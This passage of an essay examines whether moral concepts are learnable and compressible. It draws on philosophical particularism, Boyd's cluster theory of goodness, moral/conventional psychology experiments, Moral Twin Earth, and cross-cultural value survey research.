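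Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept that the foreigner has to live among the Chinese for a while to learn the word, and still insist that there is a pattern in the acts. Tsu thinks they have not shown that there must be a pattern, because McDowell's account also explains how people learn such words.

McDowell's account locates the regularity in people rather than in the acts they judge. People are finite too, so if they keep agreeing about new cases, something about how their minds work must lead them from what they see and hear to the same verdict. In principle, a scientist could describe that process without using any moral words, though the description would be enormous. The argument from learning therefore shows that people's use of moral words has some regularity that a learner with human interests and feelings can pick up from examples, but not that anyone could write it down as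 a short list of principles for a reader who lacks those interests and feelings. In terms of conditional description length, "cruel" may have a short description given a human mind and a very long one without it.

The argument also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. Väyrynen notes that people who fully understand a moral word can still misapply it, so a pattern in their judgements about cruelty need not be a pattern in what is really cruel. Holton compares ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is unlearnable. The comparison gives the particularist only limited support, because children learn a small, orderly part of arithmetic. Their moral competence might be similarly limited and orderly, so a model of it could be compact even if ethics as a whole is not.

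### Jade, tin openers and pain

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also have a second argument that doesn't depend on learning. They consider it a platitude that words apply to things because of what those things are like. That is why people challenge defenders of abortion to explain what is wrong with infanticide, and ask those who oppose contraception as unnatural whether they also oppose spectacles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts shared no non-moral pattern, it would be incredible that people consistently applied the same word to them and to nothing else.

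Tsu answers with the word "jade", which people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. He adds that the two are dissimilar only by some standards, so the platitude has no force until its defenders say which similarity metric they are using.

The things we call "jade" lack unity, but the word is easy to describe. "Jadeite or nephrite" covers every instance, and a chemist can use it to classify a stone that nobody has seen before. Tsu dismisses such disjunctions as trivial, since a moral theorist gains nothing by pointing out that all acts of stealing and killing are either stealing or killing. But for someone who wants a compact description, the value of a disjunction depends on how many items it needs, because one with two million items is hardly better than a list of cases.

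Väyrynen doubts that only moral words are shapeless. It seems impossible to say what all painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, but in his view "painful" is not an evaluative word. Biologists who describe the structure of organisms use terms that don't correspond neatly to genes or cells. Removing a gene may have no effect on an embryo's development because other genes have the same function, while removing a particular group of cells may disrupt it badly. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, add the example of tin openers, which are physical objects but make no sense to a physicist as a group, because physics has no concept of purpose. McDowell might welcome these examples, since he argues that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire in training.

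A word can be practically impossible to define in one vocabulary and easy to define in another. The village custom about the waning moon, for example, was simple for anyone who had the moon on their list. Non-moral vocabularies range from physics to everyday talk about what people want and feel. In everyday terms, cruelty is roughly causing someone to suffer out of enjoyment or indifference. This account covers the kicked dog and excludes the spinal tap, though the forgotten party invitation is a doubtful case. McDowell's outsider would do much better with terms like "suffering" and "indifference" than with a record of movements and sounds. These terms may have no definition in physics, but an account of cruelty can use them without being circular.

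### Networks trained on moral cases

Artificial neural networks can be used to study how a learner might pick up a pattern without stating it. The philosopher Paul Churchland has long argued that such networks learn by arranging cases in a space where similar ones lie close together. Andy Clark applied related ideas to moral knowledge in the 1990s. Dancy suggested that networks might show how people learn right from wrong without moral principles.

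In a 2013 paper, Marcello Guarini tested this idea with a small network that classifies acts as permissible or impermissible. In each case, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network has 8 input units, a middle layer of 24 units and a single output. It receives each case one phrase at a time, and another 24 units store the middle layer's previous state so that the network can combine each phrase with the earlier ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Networks learned faster when they had to classify each incomplete case as the phrases arrived, and some could learn only in this way.

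Guarini then treated the state of the middle layer after each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, and looked for the directions along which the 326 points varied most. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the first direction. The training data did not label which cases were alike, so the network had arranged them by similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts.

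The arrangement also bears on how analogies change people's minds. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die if he is disconnected within nine months. She argued that if disconnecting him is permissible, so is abortion after rape. Guarini had trained the network to accept letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to reject killing for the same reason. The network classed one of these killings as impermissible, but Guarini argues that, by one measure of distance, it was more similar to the permissible cases. A person who noticed such a similarity might reconsider the verdict.

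These results support Dancy less than he might have hoped. Guarini argues that the network is best understood through what he calls contributory standards, such as that killing always counts against an act and self-defence always counts in its favour, though how much each matters can vary. In his earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he questioned whether networks fit Dancy's view and proposed that people use standards of limited length and complexity to express how cases resemble one another. A network can thus learn without anyone giving it moral principles, and an observer may still be able to describe what it learned with a few rough principles.

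The network is not a compact description of its cases. Leaving out the connections from the memory units, it has 8 × 24 + 24 = 216 adjustable weights linking the input, middle and output layers. Even at two bits each, these would take up more space than a list of all 326 verdicts. The network would save space only if it correctly classified many more cases. Guarini also chose the verdicts and supplied the features, so the network never had to learn that killing and letting die were worth telling apart. Large language models, which take in ordinary descriptions of events, get much less help of this kind.

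## Is morality a natural kind?

Guarini supplied his network with the features that mattered. A learner without that help could still learn from few observations if moral features tend to occur together. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world, so that some of its members' properties can be used to predict their other properties. Birds are a natural kind, so anyone who sees feathers on an unfamiliar animal can expect it to have a beak and lay eggs.

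Clustering also shortens descriptions. Suppose a naturalist records ten yes/no properties for each bird on an island. If the properties vary independently and each occurs in half the birds, a full record takes ten bits per bird, and knowing nine of the answers doesn't help in guessing the tenth. Now suppose the island has two equally common species with opposite profiles, and each bird matches its species on any given property 95% of the time. One bit records the species, and noting the exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per property, so a full record averages fewer than four bits. After seeing a single property, the naturalist can guess any other correctly about 90% of the time.

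Slater (2015) points out in *Natural Kindness* that such guesses would be unreliable if the properties went together only by accident. Someone who thinks morality is a natural kind therefore has to show that its features go together and give some reason to expect this to continue.

### Clusters with a cause

Many philosophers took a natural kind to have an essence that all its members share, as all water has the same molecular structure. Biological species fit this account badly because their members vary and may share no essential property. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) proposed that species and many other kinds are homeostatic property clusters. The properties in such a cluster often occur together, either because the presence of some makes the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all, but a member may lack some of them.

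Boyd's example is health. Nobody can work out from the meaning of "healthy" exactly which properties belong to health, and the answers from medical research are sometimes surprising. Some people have enough of these properties to be borderline cases, and there may be no fact about whether they are healthy. Boyd thinks a sharper definition would make the word less useful, because it would draw distinctions that explain nothing.

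A cluster of this sort resembles one of Rosch's prototypes, but it exists because of causes in the world, regardless of people's concepts. Slater argues that a stable cluster is enough for a kind, even without a mechanism that holds it together. An up quark, for example, always has the same charge, spin and mass, though no mechanism seems to link these properties. Compression also requires only stability, but knowing the mechanism helps a learner judge whether the cluster will persist in unfamiliar conditions.

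### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd applies this account to goodness. He begins with human needs, which probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. Whatever satisfies an important need is a human good, and finding out which needs people have is a task for science.

He then claims that these goods cluster. In moderation they support one another, and mutual respect, democracy, customs of courtesy and access to education help keep them together. They cluster across a society rather than within a single life, because meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

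Boyd defines moral goodness as this cluster together with the mechanisms that maintain it. An act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens these mechanisms.

Finally, he explains how goodness defined this way can guide choices between goods that seem to conflict. He compares this to designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort conflict when a designer pushes one to an extreme, but a moderate design can combine them, and better engineering can provide more of all three.

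If Boyd is right, Frankena's long list of goods is more compressible than it looks, because information about a few goods in a society would help predict the rest. The exact weights people give the goods would also matter less, because two people who rank friendship and independence differently will still usually prefer the same policies if those policies tend to increase both goods or neither. Boyd uses this to explain why rival moral theories agree about nearly all actual cases but diverge over imaginary ones, where philosophers can separate the goods.

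The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* distinguishes the view that moral facts are natural facts from the view that moral words are synonymous with scientific ones. Boyd holds only the first, so he doesn't claim that "good" means "belonging to the cluster". In his theory, a word refers to a kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. People who thought goodness was whatever God commands could therefore have been talking about human well-being, just as biologists before Darwin referred to real species although they thought God had designed them.

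Boyd does not measure how strongly the goods go together, and he says his defence of the theory relies on optimistic empirical claims. The theory would be refuted, he says, if there were two or more stable ways to balance human goods, each of which unavoidably neglected some of them. For example, one society might have close families but little independence, and another the reverse. Each would teach its children to feel the favoured needs more strongly, so no single balance would suit both. A description of human goods would then need a separate entry for each balance.

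### The moral/conventional task

Moral judgement could be a psychological kind, whether or not goodness is a natural kind. The main evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that young children call an act wrong simply because adults punish it. Turiel wanted to show that they make real moral judgements. He took his criteria for such judgements from philosophers, according to Stich's *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (2019).

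In the moral/conventional task, a researcher describes a typical moral violation, such as hitting someone, or a typical breach of convention, such as chewing gum in class. The researcher then asks how serious it is, why it is wrong, whether it would be wrong in another place, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three or four treat the moral violations as wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says, and usually explain that someone gets hurt. They treat the conventions as local rules that an authority can change. Researchers have found this pattern in Nigeria, Hong Kong and the Virgin Islands, and among autistic children.

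Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, concludes that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. The evidence for objectivity comes from Goodwin and Darley, who asked people whether one side must be mistaken when two people disagree. Most said yes for statements such as "robbery is wrong", much as they did for scientific facts, but not for statements about abortion or euthanasia. Sarkissian and colleagues found that people in the United States and Singapore were less likely to say yes when the person who disagreed belonged to a remote Amazonian culture, and even less likely when an alien disagreed. Kumar infers that people consider morality more objective and general than convention, but not completely objective or general.

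Kumar needs to show that some tendency holds the four features together, not just that they often occur together. His best evidence is an experiment that Judith Smetana published in 1985. She told young children that an action with a made-up name, such as "piggling", was wrong both at home and at school. Like the naturalist on the island, the children tended to infer other properties from this one. Knowing nothing else about the action, they judged that it was serious and that permission would not make it acceptable.

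Kumar also cites James Blair's finding that psychopaths distinguish moral from conventional violations less reliably. The deficit affects several features at once, though Blair did not test objectivity. Emotion may explain this. Shaun Nichols suggests that children need normal emotional responses to acquire the distinction, which would explain why people who develop psychopathic traits after brain damage in adulthood still draw it.

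### Where the features come apart

Kumar's cluster differs from Turiel's in two ways. Turiel defined the moral domain as "prescriptive judgments of justice, rights, and welfare" (quoted in Haidt 1993). Kumar does not limit moral judgements to these subjects, because people can moralise anything. He also includes seriousness, which Turiel's school did not treat as a criterion. In some of the school's studies, participants thought it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser.

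The difference between Turiel's and Kumar's views affects what the counterexamples prove. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel told Mordecai Nisan that mixed bathing was wrong everywhere and regardless of authority. Haidt and his colleagues got similar answers from poorer participants in Brazil and the United States about cleaning a toilet with the national flag. These results show that the other features can occur without harm, which is a problem for Turiel. But generality and independence of authority still occurred together, as Kumar would expect. Nichols found a pattern that fits Kumar's view less well. American college students thought disgusting breaches of etiquette were serious and wrong regardless of authority, but not wrong everywhere.

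Some of these acts may not have seemed harmless to the people judging them. Royzman and colleagues (2011) report that perceived harm, broadly understood, was a better predictor than negative emotion of whether people moralised spitting at the dinner table and sibling incest. If that holds for other cases, harm as the judge perceives it may belong in the cluster after all.

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested how people judge harmful acts. Earlier researchers had used playground offences even with imprisoned murderers, so Kelly and colleagues also wrote scenarios about adult life. Each of their 1,635 online participants, about 84% of whom lived in the United States, judged two versions of one scenario. In six sets of scenarios, an authority either allowed or prohibited the act.

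| Harmful act | OK if allowed | OK if prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse in military training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission from an authority made a large difference, so people do not reliably judge harmful acts wrong regardless of authority. Still, in four of the six sets, most participants objected even when the authority allowed the act. Many participants also thought it acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which only 11% accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. The order of the two versions affected answers in most scenarios, so all these figures are somewhat uncertain.

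Kumar replies that participants may have thought harming sailors was always wrong in itself, but was once outweighed by ships' need for harsh discipline. He also argues that a cluster can have exceptions, so critics would have to show that the features do not generally occur together. The experiment could not show this, because it asked each participant about either authority or time and place, and so could not test whether people who consider a wrong independent of authority also consider it general. Huebner and colleagues later found the usual pattern with offences suited to adults, though Kumar accepts that researchers still need to test violations of loyalty, honour and purity.

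Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley doubt that moral judgements form a unified group, which they say would require a shared feature that supports important generalisations about every member. Sackris and Larsen (2023), in *Are There "Moral" Judgments?*, add that no subject matter is distinctive of morality, since people have moralised diet, sex and honour killing, and perpetrators of genocide have considered their acts virtuous. These are good reasons to stop looking for a definition, but they don't rule out a cluster, because a test that allows no exceptions would also exclude most biological species.

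A cluster theory can be too permissive, however. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, observes that Boyd's account requires a "large" number of shared properties without saying how many, or how finely to distinguish them. Taylor argues that for some mental categories, including emotions, there is no definite answer to whether they are kinds. Moral judgement could be another such category, because Kumar lists only four features, and two of them apply only by comparison with convention. For compression, it matters how much each feature improves predictions of the others, which can be a matter of degree.

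### What different groups call moral

People also apply the label "moral" to different things. Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese participants tended to call behaviour "immoral" when it was uncivilised rather than exceptionally harmful, while Westerners tied the word more closely to harm. Stich describes a study in which Levine and colleagues asked American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people to sort a long list of judgements into moral ones and others, and the five groups differed strikingly. Jennifer Wright and colleagues found considerable variation even among American college students.

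Edouard Machery goes further and argues that the moral domain is a historical invention. He holds that people everywhere have norms, but only some cultures divide them into moral and non-moral ones. The sorting studies do not establish this, because a Chinese word may be only a rough translation of "immoral", and people who sort acts differently can still share an idea of what a moral violation is, just as people who disagree about which foods are healthy can share an idea of health. Kumar's theory allows for this variation because it describes how people regard a moral violation without specifying which acts they count as one.

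This makes the theory easier to defend but reduces how much it can compress. Suppose a visitor learns that people in a village consider taking off one's shoes indoors a moral matter. If Kumar is right, the visitor can predict that the villagers will think it serious and won't expect the headman to be able to waive the rule. But the visitor could not have predicted from the theory that shoes mattered, and cannot use it to predict what else does.

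### Moral Twin Earth

If communities moralise different things, their moral words may refer to different things too. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used this possibility to object to Boyd in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. Putnam concluded that its inhabitants use "water" to refer to that other liquid, so they do not contradict anyone on Earth who says that water is H₂O.

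On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and decide what to do, as we do. Suppose that our use of the words is regulated by the consequences of acts, while theirs is regulated by whether acts conform to certain duties. By Boyd's theory, the two sets of words refer to different properties. If an Earthling then says that dog fighting is wrong and a Twin Earthling says it isn't, both could be right, and they would not be disagreeing. Most readers think they would be. According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons believe the problem undermines almost every theory that identifies moral properties with natural ones.

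Kumar answers that people on the two planets share a concept of the moral, with its four features, but disagree about which acts fall under it. This explains their disagreement but doesn't identify a single property that both groups are talking about. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* proposes that moral goodness means being good as a human being, so the standard depends on the kind of creature in question. Other naturalists identify morality by its function, such as making cooperation stable. But several moral codes might serve that function, and Isserow (2023), in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, discusses the common complaint that this approach admits too many codes. These replies lead back to Boyd's empirical question of whether human nature favours one way of living or several.

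### Reference magnetism

Another reply uses an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. People's use of a word usually fits many possible meanings, and Lewis suggested that the word refers to the one that best combines fit with naturalness. He proposed that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the most basic properties. On this view, called reference magnetism, a word can refer to a natural property even if people's use of the word fits it only roughly. Mark van Roojen applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended it in 2016. If one moral property is far more natural than its rivals, the moral words on both planets could refer to it even if people use them differently.

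To see what this requires, suppose the planets disagree about 20 cases out of 100. Suppose also that each candidate property gets a penalty equal to the length of its definition plus the number of a community's verdicts it gets wrong, and that community's word refers to the candidate with the lowest penalty.

| Candidate | Length | Penalty on Earth | Penalty on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits Earth's use exactly | 40 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
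| Fits Twin Earth's use exactly | 40 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| Simple compromise | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The simple compromise has the lowest penalty on both planets, so the speakers disagree about a single property. But if its definition had a length of 35, its penalty would be 45 on each planet, and each community's word would refer to a different property. The words would also refer to different properties if there were two simple candidates, each with a length of 10, and one got 5 of Earth's verdicts and 15 of Twin Earth's wrong while the other did the reverse.

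The reply therefore works only if one simple candidate exists, so it cannot be used to show that one does. If moral properties are shapeless, with no short description in non-moral terms, there is no simple property to attract moral words. Van Roojen suggests that naturalness may depend on the field of inquiry, so a property could be natural for ethics even if physicists would find it a jumble. A long definition in non-moral terms would then matter less, but people on both planets would need to share the field's standards, and the property would still have to be simpler than its rivals by those standards.

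### Which parts are kinds

Judgements about simple harms, such as one child hitting another, are the strongest candidate for a natural kind. Children in several countries treat these acts as wrong everywhere and regardless of what authorities say, and Smetana's experiment suggests that they expect such features to go together. The case is weaker for harms that institutions sometimes permit, such as corporal punishment and rough military training, because many people change their verdict when the rules change. When "moral" covers everything that people moralise, it is so far only a label. Someone who knows that an act belongs to this group can predict something about how people will react to a violation, but very little about which other acts belong.

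Goodness has not yet been shown to be a natural kind, but Boyd's hypothesis that it is one can be tested. Researchers would need to find out whether friendship, independence, security and the other goods rise and fall together across societies, and whether they still do when a society's institutions change. If the goods form two or more stable patterns, "good" may still be learnable within each society, but a learner who moved between societies would have to find out which pattern applied.

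## How few dimensions describe the values people report?

To test Boyd's hypothesis, researchers would need data on whether human goods rise and fall together. They have far more data on what people say they value, and these reported values look highly compressible. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), human belief systems "boil down to" two dimensions of difference between cultures. Schwartz arranges all personal values on a single circle. Both results concern value dimensions, axes that summarise how answers to many questions vary together.

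### How researchers find an axis

Suppose five people rate how much four things matter to them, from 0 to 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Emre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying new things | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Choosing for oneself | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Keeping traditions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Children's safety | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Researchers start with correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two sets of answers move together. Here the first two rows have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of −1 with the third. One number per person, s, is therefore enough to reproduce all three rows. Ana's s is 2, Ben's is 1, and so on down to −2 for Emre:

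trying new things = 6 + s
choosing for oneself = 7 + s
keeping traditions = 5 − 2s

Factor analysis looks for numbers like s in real data, where the fit is never perfect. It gives each person a score on the axis and each question a loading, which is the correlation between that question's answers and the scores. The square of the loading is the share of the question's variance (how widely the answers spread around their average) that the axis explains. The "variance explained" is the average of these shares over all the questions. Two axes would explain about 20% of the variance in ten unrelated questions, so a two-axis result for ten questions is interesting only if it is well above that.

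Multidimensional scaling uses the same correlations to draw a map. Each value is a point, and values whose ratings rise together lie close to each other.

Neither method can use the ratings for children's safety, because everyone gave it a 10 and ratings with no variance don't correlate with anything. The axis explains 100% of the variance in the table, yet someone who had only the axis and the five scores would not know that children's safety mattered to anyone, let alone that it mattered most to all five. To rebuild the table, they would also need the averages (6, 7, 5 and 10), which contain whatever the five people have in common and which factor analysis subtracts at the start.

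### Schwartz's circle

In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) describe earlier psychologists' lists of values as more or less arbitrary. Schwartz's theory instead arranges values in a circle according to how compatible they are. Neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, are compatible, so a person can pursue both in one action. Opposite values, such as stimulation and security, usually conflict. Adjacent values blend into one another, so researchers can divide the circle into as few as two groups or as many as 19.

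The 2012 version, with 19 values, splits six of the original ten. Benevolence, for example, becomes caring for people close to oneself and being someone they can depend on. It also adds humility and "face", the wish to avoid humiliation. If the theory is right, 19 positions on a circle are enough to roughly predict the correlations between all 171 pairs of values.

Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested this with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions of one questionnaire. The questionnaire has 57 one-sentence descriptions of what a person cares about, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale.

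They first checked whether the three portraits for each value drew similar answers. Fifteen of the 19 values passed in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Independence of thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16, and humility in only four. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, report that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

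When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the data from 49 groups, multidimensional scaling placed the values around the circle in exactly the predicted order. Every group's own map matched the combined map on the dimension that runs from social to personal concerns. On the dimension that runs from growth to self-protection, 40 groups matched, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. Many groups also did not separate three kinds of self-interest: achievement, control over people and control over resources. A model that kept these three apart met every standard of fit in only 22 groups.

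### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

Comparisons between cultures require measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers test it by modelling each answer as

answer = a + b × strength of the value + error

and checking how much of this formula the groups share. Configural invariance requires only that the same questions belong to the same value in every group. Metric invariance also requires b to be the same, so that a given difference in the value makes the same difference to the answer. Scalar invariance requires a to be the same as well, so that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer on average wherever they live.

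The Celsius and Kelvin scales would pass the metric test but fail the scalar one, because their degrees are the same size but their zeros differ. A rise of five degrees means the same on both scales, but a reading of 20 does not. Similarly, a questionnaire that passes only the metric test can show whether older people value tradition more than younger people do in both Peru and Poland, but not whether Peruvians value tradition more than Poles do.

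Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation. Self-enhancement passed neither test at first, but it came close to metric invariance once they allowed for two pairs of portraits with very similar meanings, such as having ambitions and being successful. Scalar invariance failed for all four. For self-transcendence, the fit index fell from 0.947 to 0.877, and a fall of more than 0.01 counts against invariance. They had expected scalar invariance to fail with so many groups, and they think smaller sets of countries might pass.

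They conclude from the metric results that the values have virtually the same meaning in all 49 groups. The test doesn't fully support this, because it checks only whether answers are related to each other in the same way in each group. For example, the single mothers and the older people's supporters in Osman and d'Inverno's study could each have given consistent answers about fairness while calling opposite arrangements fair.

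### Where the circle flattens

The circle looks less universal under stricter tests. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, point out that multidimensional scaling is biased towards finding circles. They used a method that can reject a circle, because it checks whether correlations fall steadily as values get further apart and rise again past the opposite side. They sorted 318 tables of correlations among the original ten values, from 251,239 people in 65 countries, into eight clusters with similar patterns and tested each cluster.

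Three clusters fitted the theory well. In two others, the values clearly did not form the predicted circle. Achievement, power, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction were grouped on one side and the other five values on the opposite side, which is close to a single axis. In another cluster, all ten values fell within half the circle, as they would if some people gave higher ratings to every value. Culture alone did not explain the differences. One of the clusters that did not fit came mostly from Eastern European samples in the European Social Survey, but other Eastern European samples were in a cluster that came close to the predicted order.

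*Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (Fontaine et al., 2008) compared the values of students and teachers in 38 countries. Chance differences between samples explained some of the departures from the average structure, but not all. The contrast between growth values, such as self-direction and universalism, and protection values, such as security and power, was weaker in less developed countries.

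The growth–protection axis can explain much more of the variance in people's answers in some countries than in others. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, estimated this share in 33 countries. It was 22% in Austria in 2002 and 2% in Turkey in 2008. Across the 98 samples, the share correlated at 0.69 with an index of economic and social development. Where the axis explains almost no variance, the circle of values flattens into a thin ellipse.

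Schwartz and Cieciuch, who found a weaker version of the same trend, suggest that development gives people more freedom to pursue growth. But part of the trend may come from how people answer questionnaires. Strack and Dobewall also estimated that a tendency to agree with every portrait accounted for between 12% of the variance in Belgium and 32% in Turkey, where in 2008 it explained far more than the two value axes together. The growth–protection axis tended to be weaker in samples with more of this agreement. Under either explanation, someone who learned the circle from Austrian answers would expect a conflict that hardly appears in Turkish answers.

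### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use ten questions from the World Values Survey to map whole countries, rather than values, on two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in countries near the traditional end put more weight on God, national pride, respect for authority and obedience in children, and are more opposed to abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People in countries near the survival end put economic and physical security first, are less happy and less trusting, condemn homosexuality and avoid signing petitions. Inglehart and Welzel link the first axis to industrialisation and the second to the rise of economies based on services and knowledge.

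In Inglehart and Welzel's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the two axes explain 71% of the variance in national average answers to the ten questions. Among individuals from 65 societies, the axes explain 26% and 13% of the variance, or 39% together.

The map is less informative about individuals than these percentages suggest. Compared with guessing the overall average for every answer, knowing each respondent's position on the map reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, because 61% of the variance is unexplained and the square root of 0.61 is 0.78. For national averages, the error falls by nearly half. Countries are easier to summarise than people because averaging over a thousand respondents mostly cancels out random errors and personal quirks.

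The choice of questions also matters. Inglehart and Welzel chose the ten questions because they had tracked the two axes in an earlier analysis and appeared in all four waves of the survey. In that earlier analysis, which covered many more questions in 43 societies, two axes explained a little over half the variance between countries. Inglehart and Welzel could have made the axes look more coherent by choosing five questions about religion, but they deliberately covered a wider range. The map also describes lasting differences between countries. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between countries' positions in successive waves.

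It is less clear whether the questions measure the same thing everywhere. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes how he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test the index of self-expression values. The structure of the answers differed so much between countries that his models never reached a solution.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues reply in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that such failures come largely from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. For example, in 24 of the 77 societies that answered the question about homosexuality, at least 95% of people chose the disapproving half of the scale. When nearly everyone gives similar answers, those answers can't correlate strongly with anything, even if people understand the question exactly as the Dutch do. Welzel and colleagues would instead judge an index by whether it relates to other things, such as democracy, as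 theory predicts.

Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that this check already assumes the index is comparable across countries, and give two examples where ignoring invariance badly distorts the conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answer with a mathematical proof that differences in national averages can make invariance tests fail. If they are right, a failed test does not show whether people understand a question the same way. When answers cluster at one end of a scale, the correlations between them contain little information about meaning.

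### Differences within countries

Inglehart and Welzel argue that values vary far more between societies than within them. The share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 98% in some countries to 3% in others. On their map, men and women from the same country lie close together, as do graduates and non-graduates, while most other nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians. (A standard deviation here is the typical distance between people in a country and that country's average.) In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker add that members of different religions in the same society differ much less than countries do.

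These comparisons are between group averages, and individuals can differ a great deal even when the averages of men and women coincide. Similarly, nationality can be the best single predictor of a person's values and still leave most of the differences between people unexplained. For example, if two countries of equal size have averages one standard deviation apart on some axis, and scores in each are normally distributed with the same spread, only 20% of the total variance is between the countries. A randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a randomly chosen person from the other about a quarter of the time. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, half of the variance is between the countries.

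The balance also depends on the questions. The map uses specific, divisive questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, while Schwartz's portraits describe general goals such as being dependable. Cultures can therefore look very different on one questionnaire and quite similar on the other.

### One kind of fairness or two

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, shows how much the number of dimensions depends on what researchers ask. The theory is about moral judgement more than values in general. Its original questionnaire scored people on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced fairness with equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned).

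Their first study, with 840 people in the United States and India, shows that two countries can have nearly the same average fairness score but disagree about what is fair. On the old fairness scale, the averages were 3.59 and 3.56. But when asked whether sharing a bonus fairly means giving everyone the same amount, Americans averaged 2.11 out of 5 and Indians 3.02. Both groups agreed that a hard-working person deserves to succeed, averaging 4.42 and 4.40.

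The number six was partly a choice. In a second study, which added a small sample from Iran, statistical tests suggested between five and seven factors depending on the settings, and Atari and colleagues specified six. Factor analysis also can't find a concern that the questionnaire doesn't ask about. Filial piety, for example, has no segment of its own on Schwartz's circle and no foundation in Haidt's theory. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of the field, counts 13 articles that measure filial piety, compared with 34 that use Schwartz's values and ten that use moral foundations.

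Questionnaire designers also have a reason to leave out values that everyone shares, because a question everyone answers alike can't distinguish one person from another. Atari and colleagues checked their questions for answers that clustered at either end of the scale. They discarded "I believe everyone should have equal opportunities in life", which had averaged about 4.3 in both countries. They also considered wording and overlap with other questions, so they may have dropped it for another reason. But strictly removing questions with clustered answers will remove the most widely shared values before the analysis begins.

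### What the axes leave out

Average ratings retain some information that the axes leave out. Schwartz and Cieciuch report how important each of the 19 values was in each group, relative to the average importance of all 19. Caring for people close to oneself ranked highest, with a median score across groups of 0.79 points above average, and power over other people ranked lowest, at 1.40 points below. That gap of 2.2 points is much larger than most differences between cultures. Even for tradition, the value on which cultures varied most, the middle half of the groups spanned only about 0.6 points. The 75th-percentile score for either kind of power was lower than the 25th-percentile score for any other value.

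The exact figures are unreliable because scalar invariance failed and most of the samples were convenience samples, many made up of people in their early twenties. People may also exaggerate how much they care about others, and they may not act on the values they report. Still, the ranking resembles one that Schwartz and Anat Bardi found in 2001 with a different questionnaire in 62 countries. If the ranking is even roughly right, a single list of 19 averages describes much of what these groups have in common, though it adds nothing to the variance that the axes explain.

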